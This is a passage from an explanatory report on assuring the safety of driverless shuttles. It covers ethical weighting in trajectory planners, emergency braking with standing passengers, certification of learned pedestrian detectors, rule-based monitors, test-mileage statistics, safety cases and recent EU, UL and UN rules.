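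In a 2019 article, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan answer the objection that dilemmas are unrealistic by describing a "statistical" version that arises in ordinary driving. The car never chooses a victim, but over time its position in the lane changes how many cyclists and how many passengers die. They compare this with bull bars, metal bars on the front of some cars that can protect the vehicle while putting pedestrians at greater risk. Regulators could see this trade-off only in the statistics, not in any single crash, and Europe restricted the bars.

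This seems a good defence of the subject but a weaker one of the Moral Machine's method, because people's views on whether a car should hit a doctor or a burglar don't help an engineer choose a passing distance.

### Writing fairness into a cost function

The software that plans a vehicle's path, or trajectory, searches for the one that minimizes a cost function, and an engineer can include the distribution of risk in that function. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich did this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

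Their planner estimates a risk for each person on each path, which is the probability of a collision times the expected harm. The total cost combines risk, mobility and comfort. The risk part is a weighted sum of four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M + w_R J_R.

The first term, named after Bayes, reflects overall risk. The second reflects inequality between people's risks, the third reflects the position of the worst-off person (the "maximin" principle), and the fourth reflects people's responsibility for the danger. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If no path stays below that limit, or every path leads to a collision, the planner switches to a different cost function, so the same software covers both ordinary driving and unavoidable crashes.

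A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the terms can conflict. The shuttle is overtaking a cyclist while a car approaches, and it can pass close to either the cyclist or the car. Lower scores are better.

| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the shuttle's passenger | 1 | 2 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 6 | 3 |
| Risk to the car's driver | 1 | 4 |
| Overall risk (sum) | 8 | 9 |
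| Inequality (sum of the differences between each pair) | 10 | 4 |
| Worst-off person | 6 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 24 | 17 |
| Total with overall risk weighted 10 times | 96 | 98 |

With equal weights, the shuttle gives the cyclist more room. If the engineer multiplies the weight for overall risk by ten, the shuttle passes close to the cyclist instead. Both versions include the same ethical principles, so an assessor can learn little about how the shuttle will behave from a manufacturer's claim that its planner "takes fairness into account".

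The inequality term can also make the shuttle choose a path that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a third path has risks of 5 for the passenger, 6 for the cyclist and 5 for the driver. This is worse for two people than passing close to the cyclist, and better for nobody. But its inequality score is only 2, so its total with equal weights is 16 + 2 + 6 = 24, the same as for passing close to the cyclist. With slightly more weight on equality, the shuttle would take the third path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer can avoid the problem by first discarding any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available path.

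Geisslinger's planner gives less weight to the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger. Suppose the cyclist has ignored a give-way sign, and the shuttle halves the cyclist's risk in its calculation. Passing close to the cyclist then comes out best on all three scores in the example. Some people will find this fair to the car's driver, who obeyed the rules. But a child who chases a ball into the road has also caused the danger, and most people would not want the shuttle to give less weight to the child's risk. The software would need a way to distinguish the child from the cyclist, and age is one of the characteristics that EU law won't let it use in an unavoidable crash.

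Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios, which helps show how different weights move risk between people. But the risks come from models of how likely collisions are and how much harm they cause, so the simulations can't establish that the planner would injure fewer people on real roads.

Other planners differ mainly in whose risk they count. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) uses a neural network to predict movements and picks the path with the lowest risk, to maximise the overall benefit. A planner that minimised only the sum in the table would pass close to the cyclist, because that gives 8 instead of 9.

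*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares three perspectives. An *egoistic* planner minimises the risk that others pose to its own vehicle, an *altruistic* one minimises the risk that the vehicle poses to others, and a *collective* one takes the average of the two. The altruistic cost at each step of the plan is

(w / N) × the sum over all N other road users of γ × (risk to that user),

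where w is a weight and γ is a discount that can make risks further in the future count for less.

The egoistic version looks unacceptable under EU law, at least where lives are at stake, because it gives no weight to people outside the vehicle. The other two seem compatible with the clause on people inside the vehicle and outside it.

Dividing by N is a less obvious value judgement. If a pedestrian facing a risk of 10 is alone, the average risk is 10. If nine other people are standing safely on the pavement, the average falls to 1, even though the pedestrian is in just as much danger. The division doesn't matter when the planner compares two paths in the same street by risk alone, because it divides both risks by the same number. But the planner also weighs risk against staying close to its intended route and speed, so one person's danger counts for less in a crowded street unless the engineer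 raises w to compensate. An assessor who checked only that the planner was "altruistic" could easily miss this.

### Is the formula reasoning about ethics?

Geisslinger's planner is harder to classify than an emergency brake. While driving, it calculates quantities that represent moral principles and combines them when they conflict. This resembles Moor's description of an explicit ethical agent. The planner also does more than the counting car because it compares what happens to different people.

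But people chose the principles and the weights, and programmed them in before the journey. The planner would behave identically if its terms were called "cost 1" to "cost 4", so, as with the counting car, the ethics might exist only in the engineer's notes. The planner also can't detect omissions from its list of principles, such as the difference between a reckless cyclist and a frightened child.

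I would therefore call it a value judgement made during design, although a more elaborate one than a speed limit. Someone who thinks comparing people's risks at run time is already moral reasoning could reasonably disagree. Either way, the assessor has to examine who chose the weights, how they justified them, and whether the software calculates the risks correctly. A written formula helps here because people outside the company can see the weights and object to them.

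### Braking with passengers on their feet

The conflict that the shuttle is most likely to meet is between a pedestrian in front of it and passengers standing inside. As described earlier, the EU's limit in normal driving with standing passengers is 2.4 m/s², and the European Commission allows a vehicle to exceed it in an emergency. From 25 km/h, with a delay of half a second, the results are:

| Braking | Stopping distance | If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead |
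|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | 13.5 m | The shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 9.5 m | The shuttle stops 2.5 m short |
| 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | The shuttle stops 4.5 m short |

In this case, the shuttle could calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid the pedestrian, just under 2.9 m/s², instead of choosing between the first two rows. This would spare the passengers some of the jolt, but it leaves no room for error. If the road is a little slippery or the sensors have overestimated the distance, the shuttle will hit the pedestrian, so the engineer has to decide how much harder it should brake to leave a safety margin.

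People argued about this trade-off in comments on the European Commission's draft. Navya and CITA, which represents vehicle inspection bodies, both asked where the figure of 2.4 m/s² came from. The only reply in the margin was a question about whether it was a German value for buses. UITP, the public transport association, objected to requiring full braking because human bus drivers don't brake like that. Dutch officials reported that the main lesson from their trials was that shuttles have to cope with people who step out with little warning. The underlying conflict is evidently not rare, even if dramatic crash dilemmas are.

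The draft assumed braking of only 2.4 m/s² with standing passengers, even for a pedestrian. It required the vehicle to avoid a collision if

time to collision ≥ speed / (2 × braking) + 0.1 s + 0.06 s,

where the last two terms allow for starting to brake and for the braking to build up. At 25 km/h, this comes to 1.6 seconds, or about 11 m. The shuttle could have hit anyone who entered its lane closer than that and still have met this requirement. The final version assumes 6 m/s² for pedestrians and cyclists, which reduces the distance to about 5 m. (The requirement covers only people who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they entered the lane, so the shuttle has some time to react beforehand.) In effect, the Commission decided between 2021 and 2022 that standing passengers should accept a much higher risk of falling to protect people in the road.

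For a vehicle that cuts in, the European Commission kept 2.4 m/s². This is reasonable if the vehicle is a car, whose metal shell protects its occupants. It is less reasonable if it is a motorcycle, which seems to count as a vehicle under the wording, although its rider is as exposed as a cyclist.

The shuttle also has to decide when to brake hard, because many people who look as if they might step out never do. Suppose that hard braking seriously injures a passenger once in 1,000 stops, and that being hit at 10 km/h seriously injures a pedestrian one time in 20. If p is the probability that the person really will be in the way, hard braking prevents more serious injuries than it causes when

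p × 1/20 > 1/1,000,

which means when p is above 2%. A manufacturer that waits until p reaches 10% is treating a passenger's injury as five times as important as a pedestrian's. It may never have thought of the threshold in these terms. An assessor could calculate the ratio from the manufacturer's own data and ask for a justification, although the EU clause on people inside and outside refers to human life, so a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't apply to broken wrists.

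The operator has better options than finding the perfect threshold. It could require everybody to sit and wear a belt, which would make hard braking much safer but reduce the number of passengers and exclude some who can't manage a belt. It could also have the shuttle slow down near parked vans and busy crossings, as a careful driver would. At 15 km/h, braking at 2.4 m/s² stops the shuttle in 5.7 m, which is shorter than even the hardest stop from 25 km/h in the table. Slowing down protects both the pedestrian and the standing passengers, and adds about ten seconds for every 100 m.

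## Producing evidence for learned software and rare events

Most driverless vehicles detect pedestrians with a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Developers collect many labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until a neural network's outputs mostly match the labels. These vehicles are harder to certify because the usual methods for checking software don't work well on weights. A separate problem is that fatal accidents are so rare that ordinary testing will hardly ever produce one.

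### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. A reviewer can then find unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement. This works for a requirement such as "brake if the distance is below 10 m", which may correspond to a single line of code.

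The requirement "detect pedestrians" is different because a reviewer can't trace it through the software. The shuttle has to stop for a person on foot, but also for someone in a wheelchair, a crawling toddler and a man in a dinosaur costume. Even a perfect definition in words wouldn't make the requirement traceable, because the network works with the brightness of pixels and no single weight represents a leg. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar, describes a "semantic gap" between how engineers understand a task and the features that the software uses.

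Measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. For ordinary software, testers check that their tests have run every branch of the program, such as both "brake" and "don't brake". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input. A single picture can therefore give 100% coverage.

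Developers can still write a performance requirement, such as detecting 99.9% of pedestrians at 30 m, but its meaning depends on who is in the test data. If nobody collected pictures of wheelchair users, the shuttle can pass without anyone knowing whether it detects them. Choosing and labelling the pictures both involve value judgements made in design. For example, a contractor who draws boxes around people may have to decide whether a baby in a sling counts as a second person.

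Some learned functions avoid this difficulty. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Testers can presumably check the network's answer for any flight against the old algorithm's, but no algorithm supplies the right answers for detecting pedestrians. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, agreed on a method for certifying the network.

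### The newer documents and their status

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, applies to any sector. It describes using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to help develop safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes a companion specification, TS 22440, that will set requirements on the same subjects.

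In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Sector | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road | Published December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General | Published January 2024 |
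| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General | In preparation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft |
| EASA's specifications | Aviation | Proposed November 2025, not yet adopted |

ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of TS 22440 Part 3 in April 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page gives 31 December 2026 as the target for ED-324, about six months later than Bezzecchi and colleagues expected. Comments on EASA's proposal closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them.

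ISO/PAS 8800 helps each project build its own safety argument, but it doesn't set an acceptable miss rate for pedestrian detection. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk.

### Data, conditions, unfamiliar inputs and retraining

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises a two-way link between each safety requirement and the requirements for data. If the shuttle must detect wheelchair users at dusk, the developers need enough pictures of wheelchair users at dusk. A reviewer who finds these pictures missing can also see which safety requirement lacks support. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, covers the completeness, accuracy and correct labelling of data, and calls for records that show how developers produced each version of the software.

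Developers also have to test on data they did not use for training. This is easy to get wrong with video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the software will look better than it is.

Testing each condition separately takes a lot of data. Suppose the limit is 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of no misses among n different pedestrians would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A tester therefore needs about that many without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. Testing all 243 combinations of conditions from the earlier ODD example would take about 730,000 pedestrians. In practice, developers have to merge conditions, and how they merge them determines which weaknesses they can find.

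The wording of a performance requirement also matters. Abbaspour and colleagues give example requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. The software should be right at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. If it checks five times a second, it makes 180,000 checks in ten hours, so the 99% figure alone would allow 1,800 errors. The requirements would also let accuracy differ by up to 2% between conditions, but a fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors.

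**Unfamiliar inputs.** A network trained to choose between "car", "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "background" will put even an unfamiliar sight, such as a person hidden behind a mattress they are carrying, into one of these groups, sometimes with high confidence. Developers can add a detector that flags pictures that differ too much from the training data. Under EASA's guidance, the learned component also needs its own ODD, separate from the whole system's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a preprint, notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define one. For the shuttle's camera, it might include measurable properties such as brightness, blur and the number of pixels that a person fills, but whether a picture contains only familiar kinds of object can't be measured in this way.

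False alarms can also stop a shuttle needlessly. At 10 pictures a second, one camera takes 432,000 pictures in a 12-hour day. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 would raise about 43 false alarms per shuttle per day, or more than 4,000 across the fleet. Developers could require several alarms in a row before the shuttle responds, which delays the response, or make the shuttle slow down instead of stopping.

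**Retraining.** The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and its first approvals will cover only the fixed kind. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. A new version can be better on average and still make new errors. Suppose the old version misses 100 pedestrians in a test set, and the new one detects 50 of these but misses 30 others. The total falls to 80, but the 30 new misses should be examined before the update is released, because the lower total would be a poor reason to release it if most of those 30 pedestrians were children.

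Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the vehicle, for example by rounding the weights. EASA expects them to show that the conversion does not degrade the network's behaviour.

Aviation is more cautious than the car industry about where learned components may be used. Aircraft systems have assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for those whose failure would be minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, and that EASA will initially accept no learned components at A or B. A detector that has to prevent deaths would probably need level A or B. Carmakers face no comparable limit, because ISO/PAS 8800 covers any vehicle AI that might have a safety requirement.

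EASA's draft guidance has since come closer to covering machines like the shuttle. In June 2026 EASA extended it to "advanced automation", in which people may intervene little or not at all, and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish its analysis of reinforcement learning until mid-2027.

### Surrounding the learned part with a monitor

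Engineers can also leave the learned component largely unproven and constrain it with a simpler device that they can verify. On the pallet arm, a learned program chose where to put each box, and a conventional safety function controlled when the arm stopped. On the shuttle, a learned planner could propose a path, and a monitor could apply the brakes if the path broke one of a few fixed rules. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to model neural networks formally, but they report successful experiments in verifying planning and decision-making components. They also consider formal methods well suited to specifying monitors.

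The best-known set of rules for road vehicles is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another vehicle starts from a worst case. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The minimum safe gap is

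d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time, a is the rear vehicle's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the braking that the rear vehicle will at least achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking of the front vehicle. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear vehicle needs to stop. The last is the distance that the front vehicle travels while it stops.

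Suppose the shuttle follows a van, both at 25 km/h. The shuttle responds in half a second, might accelerate at 1 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The van can brake at 8 m/s². The gap comes to

3.5 + 0.1 + 6.9 − 3.0 = 7.5 m.

If the shuttle keeps at least this gap, and brakes whenever the gap shrinks to the limit, it cannot hit the van from behind while the assumptions hold. This is a proof, and an assessor can check it in an afternoon. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

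| Change in the assumptions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 m |
| The van brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 6.5 m |
| The shuttle brakes at only 2.4 m/s², to protect standing passengers | 12.1 m |
| The shuttle takes 1 second to respond | 12.3 m |

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an engineers' association, lists the assumptions that a safety model of this kind has to include, such as how hard other road users might reasonably brake or accelerate and how quickly they respond. It doesn't set the values, so somebody still has to choose between 6 and 8 m/s² for the van. That means deciding how unlikely a braking manoeuvre has to be before the shuttle may ignore it, and neither value covers a van that hits a wall, which stops faster.

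The proof also assumes that the measurements are right. If the sensors report a gap of 9 m when it is really 6 m, the monitor will see no problem. Should the van then brake as hard as it can, the shuttle could hit it at about 12.5 km/h in the worst case. If the camera takes the man with the mattress for part of a parked lorry, there isn't even a gap to calculate. The guarantee therefore has the form

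probability of causing a collision ≤ probability of a relevant perception error + probability that an assumption fails,

and a better proof can't reduce either term on the right.

Giving the monitor its own sensor helps. A laser scanner that triggers the brakes for anything solid in the shuttle's path doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian, but it will also brake for a cloud of steam or a thick hedge branch. If it wrongly stops each shuttle once every ten hours, the fleet will make 120 needless hard stops a day. If one in 1,000 hard stops seriously injures a passenger, these needless stops would cause about 44 serious injuries a year. The monitor needs a much lower rate of false alarms or a gentler first response.

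Someone also has to decide what happens when the monitor and the learned component disagree. If the vehicle can nearly always stop safely, the cautious choice is to let either one stop it. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider arbitration still an open question in general. They warn that monitors may restrict a system too much, and that it may be impossible to write a rule-based monitor for some learned components. A learned monitor would avoid the second problem, but it would need the same kind of evidence as the component it guards.

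### How many hours without a death

For most learned components, then, much of the evidence has to come from testing. The EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour shows how much testing that could take. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a manufacturer needs a T so large that a fleet at exactly this rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

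T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours.

The 100 shuttles run 438,000 hours a year, so the test would take 68 years. A single death in that period would extend it to about 47 million hours, or 108 years. After one year without a death, the manufacturer could claim only that the rate was below about 7 deaths per million hours, which is 68 times the target.

A shuttle that is safer than the target could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the target, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. Even a shuttle ten times safer than the target would fail about a quarter of the time.

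Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the classic version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

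A larger fleet would accumulate operating hours faster. Shuttles in 1,000 towns would reach 30 million hours in 25 days, but the towns would have to let them onto the streets first. If the true death rate were ten times the target, about 30 people would die in that time.

The calculation also assumes that the shuttle stays the same. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version accumulates only 36,500 hours. Troubitsyna and colleagues raise this objection to a practice they have seen in industry, in which a company drives many miles with a safety driver, removes the driver, and extrapolates from the miles without a crash. They add that the company may respond to a crash by arguing that it doesn't count or that the next version has fixed the cause. The safety driver also prevents some crashes, so the record from those miles doesn't measure the software alone.

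They also discuss a proposal to start from the confidence that the other safety evidence justifies, and update it with operating data using Bayes' theorem. Suppose an assessor thinks, before the service begins, that there is a 90% chance that the rate is 10⁻⁸ and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁶. After a year without a death, the chance of the worse rate falls to about 7%. It drops below 5% after less than two years, compared with 68 years for the test that assumes no prior confidence. But the assessor was already 90% confident in the lower rate at the start, and ruled out every rate between the two without any data. Someone who thought 3 × 10⁻⁷ was possible would have to wait much longer.

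### Testing scenarios and counting smaller accidents

Testers can save time by skipping the hours in which nothing happens. They break the risk down by scenario:

deaths per hour = sum over scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a collision × chance that the collision is fatal).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of each shuttle once in its 12-hour day, and 1 in 50 collisions would be fatal. If the manufacturer allots half the target, 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to this scenario, the chance of a collision must be at most

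5 × 10⁻⁸ × 12 × 50 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.

Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 encounters without a collision. At five minutes each, they would take nearly a year of continuous work on a test track. This is far less than 68 years, but it covers only one scenario and half the risk. The result also depends on the testers knowing how often the scenario occurs, their version of it resembling the real one, and the list of scenarios being complete.

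Testers can save more time by running difficult cases more often than they occur on the street. If a child emerges from behind a van in 1 encounter in 100 on the street but in every test run, each collision in the tests counts as a hundredth of a collision. This works as long as the testers know the real proportion. They also have to test the easy cases, because the software may fail in a case that looks easy to a person.

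Counting less severe, more frequent events also reduces the burden. Kalra and Paddock's method needs only about 3.9 million miles to show that injuries are no more frequent than under human drivers. For the shuttles, suppose that ordinary minibuses have 500 collisions for every death. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour then corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. The fleet could show that its collision rate was below this limit after 60,000 hours without a collision, which takes 50 days.

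The weak point is the ratio of 500 collisions to 1 death, which comes from human drivers. A shuttle may avoid nearly all the small bumps that people have while parking, leaving mostly collisions with pedestrians it never detected. If 1 in 100 of its collisions is fatal, the same 50 days show only that the death rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the target.

Near misses are more frequent still, and engineers can try to extrapolate from them to collisions, but this assumes that the two have the same causes. A shuttle that brakes late will record many close calls before it hits anyone. But if a shuttle passes close to a person it has not detected, its log may not show the near miss. The manufacturer needs an independent record, such as roadside camera footage, to find these cases.

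### Showing that a simulation is credible

Manufacturers do much of this work in simulation because a computer can run 100,000 encounters overnight. The simplest method is to give the shuttle's planning software a list of objects with exact positions, which tests the planner but skips the learned detector. Testing the detector requires artificial camera pictures, and a network may detect a computer-drawn pedestrian with clean edges more easily than a real one in drizzle.

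More runs reduce statistical uncertainty but don't correct such errors. Suppose in 1 encounter in 1,000 the low sun reflects off a wet road in a way the simulator can't reproduce, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian in a tenth of these encounters. The real chance of a collision is then at least 10⁻⁴, more than three times the limit in the example, yet a million simulated runs could all end safely.

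The EU's rules on driverless vehicles include a credibility assessment for simulation tools. It covers how the manufacturer manages the tools and their versions, the experience of the people who use them, and the origin of the input data. The manufacturer must also describe known limitations, check that the code calculates what it should, and compare simulated results with physical tests.

Comparing the track results with the simulation is the most informative part, provided the manufacturer chooses demanding tests. If the shuttle stops with 5 m to spare in both, the agreement shows little, because a poor model would also have predicted it. A better test uses an encounter in which the simulator predicts a margin of only 20 cm. The engineers should write down the prediction and the acceptable error before the test, because they may be tempted to adjust the simulator's friction value afterwards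 until the results match. They can then repeat the test with a dummy pedestrian, in rain, and at dusk.

Even then, the physical tests support the simulator's accuracy only near the conditions tested. An assessor can reasonably accept it for a slightly higher speed or a different dummy position, but snow or a crowd would require new physical tests.

### Rare events that are common as a group

Any one kind of strange event, such as a man carrying a mattress, may be too rare to deserve much attention. But there are so many kinds that together they can be frequent. Engineers often call this a long or heavy tail.

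Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event on the town's streets, and each occurs once in a million shuttle hours. The fleet will meet any particular kind only about once in two years, but it will meet some strange event every 100 shuttle hours, or 12 times a day.

If the manufacturer dealt with each kind of strange event only after it first happened, most kinds would remain unfixed after a year, because the fleet would have met only about 35% of them. Even if the engineers fixed that 35% perfectly, the shuttles would still meet about eight unfixed strange events a day. Most of these would be harmless, since an ordinary response such as braking is often good enough, but the engineers would not know in advance which ones.

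They can at least estimate how much they haven't seen. The Good–Turing method, from statistics, takes the number of kinds seen exactly once and divides it by the total number of events. In this example, the fleet would record about 4,380 events in the year, and about 2,830 kinds would have occurred exactly once. The estimate is

2,830 / 4,380 ≈ 65%,

so about two in three of the next strange events will be of a new kind. The engineers don't need to know that there are 10,000 kinds to calculate this. They do need to sort the events consistently, because someone who files the mattress and a large cardboard box together under "bulky load" will get a lower figure than someone who separates them.

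A high figure is a reason to prefer measures that work for many kinds of rare event at once. Stopping for any solid object covers the mattress, the box and the dinosaur costume, and slowing down when the scene looks unfamiliar gives every sensor more time. These measures still have gaps. The mirror that two people carry across the road can fool a camera and often a laser scanner. An ultrasonic parking sensor can detect glass, but only within a few metres, so the shuttle would already have to be moving slowly to stop in time.

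## Presenting the safety case and obtaining approval

By this stage the manufacturer has thousands of pages of hazard analyses, failure rates and test results. It still has to explain why they show that the shuttle is safe enough for the town route. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Safety cases are older than driverless vehicles. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that they make the operator, who understands the system, responsible for finding and managing the risks, instead of relying only on prescriptive rules. This suits new technology because nobody has yet written detailed rules for it. It also means the party with the most to gain from approval writes the argument for it.

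### A small case for the shuttle

A safety case must include an argument as well as test results. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, covers low-speed automated vehicles like the shuttle. It describes the safety argument as an explanation of why the evidence is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle's overall safety is acceptable.

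The invented case below covers a single hazard, a pedestrian who steps out at least 10 m ahead of the shuttle. The main claim is that, within the ODD, the shuttle hits no more than 3 in 100,000 of these pedestrians. The argument is that the shuttle misses the pedestrian if it detects them in time, orders and applies the brakes, and stops within 10 m. Claim 1 allows 2 failures in 100,000 and Claim 2 allows 1, which add up to the 3 in the main claim.

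| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The sensors detect the pedestrian too late in at most 2 in 100,000 encounters | No late detections among 150,000 pedestrians on the route, in dry weather and in rain, from June to August between 07:00 and 19:00. Staff counted the pedestrians on separate roadside cameras. |
| 2. The computer or the brakes fail to respond in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters | A fault tree that includes shared causes, and 300,000 brake commands on a test bench without a failure |
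| 3. If they respond, the shuttle stops within 10 m | Track tests with a full load and worn tyres, from 25 km/h on dry and wet asphalt and from 15 km/h on wet leaves |
| 4. The shuttle carries passengers only within its ODD | Tests of every limit in the ODD, and records of the morning inspections |

Claims 1 and 2 each have enough trials to support them with 95% confidence. However, one of the four claims is weakly linked to its evidence.

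A complete case would have hundreds of claims. It would also need an argument about what happens when the shuttle is outside its ODD. University of York guidance on autonomous systems treats this as a separate task, in which developers define a strategy for minimising risk outside the ODD, check it, and add a part to the case about it.

HORIBA MIRA's proposed process has two safety case reports, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about the deployment. For the shuttle, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for the first three claims. Claim 4 depends on the operator's staff, who have to look for leaves and ice every morning. If the manufacturer assumes that staff check the whole route, but the operator's manual only requires them to check the depot exit, each report can look sound by itself, so somebody has to read them together.

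### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for judging safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the company to state its own claims, including what it counts as acceptably safe, and to support them with arguments and evidence for the vehicle's whole life, from design through maintenance to disposal. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

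Most of the standard consists of long lists of prompts, which are things a safety case should address, such as weather, lighting, unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and faults in development tools. Mandatory prompts apply to every case. A company can skip a required prompt only if the prompt cannot apply to its product, and can skip a highly recommended one only if it explains why. The other prompts are optional. The standard also lists known pitfalls.

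These prompts are useful because an argument can be logical and still omit something. In the shuttle's case, a prompt about lighting would lead to the weak link in claim 1. The ODD allows the shuttle to run at 10 lux, roughly the light under good street lamps, and in December the sun sets before 16:00 in parts of northern Europe. But the evidence was collected from June to August between 07:00 and 19:00, in broad daylight, so it includes nobody who stepped out in the dark.

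Suppose one encounter in ten happens in dim light, and the sensors detect 1 in 2,000 of these people too late. That gives

0.1 × 1/2,000 = 5 in 100,000

over all encounters, which breaks the main claim even if the shuttle is perfect by day. The fleet would have nearly two such late detections a year. The manufacturer can collect recordings in winter, or raise the light limit in the ODD and leave the shuttles in the depot on winter afternoons. Counting another 150,000 pedestrians in summer would not help.

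Lists of prompts also have a weakness. A team can answer 500 prompts with a sentence each and feel that it has been thorough.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to check whether the case is complete, whether each argument holds, and whether the evidence supports it. The assessor doesn't repeat all the tests or take over responsibility for the shuttle's safety. For claim 1, the assessor would compare the dates of the recordings with the ODD, ask for the raw data, and send the case back. Preferably, someone else designs the remedy, since people find it hard to be critical of their own work. UL 4600 allows the assessor to belong to the company presenting the case, so the assessor may be less independent than a third-party certifier.

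### What the United Nations adopted

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted rules for automated driving systems that also rely on safety cases. The forum held two votes, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first and unanimously backed the text that became the draft of Regulation No. 185. In the second, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same requirements to a 1998 agreement as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

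The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, so it applies to the shuttle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the GTR requires a safety management system, tests in simulation and on both tracks and real roads, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after the vehicle enters service.

**Safety management.** A safety management system is the organisation and processes a manufacturer uses to keep a product safe over its life. Connected Automated Driving reports that the system has to cover development, production, deployment and monitoring, and that it is subject to audit. The audit matters because an assessor sees only a small part of the manufacturer's work. Suppose a junior engineer notices that the shuttle's recordings all come from summer. Whether this delays the launch depends on whether the engineer can tell someone with the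 authority to stop the launch.

The draft guidance on the UN rules covers the contents of the company's safety policy, such as its principles, recognition of the risks, organisational structure and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety. Some of the wording became weaker during drafting. GlobalAutoRegs describes a July 2026 proposal to drop the expectation that companies actively develop and maintain competence through structured training, and to focus on whether training plans exist. Another proposal referred to the existence of communication channels instead of "effective" ones. Auditors can easily check that a plan or channel exists, but the engineer needs it to work.

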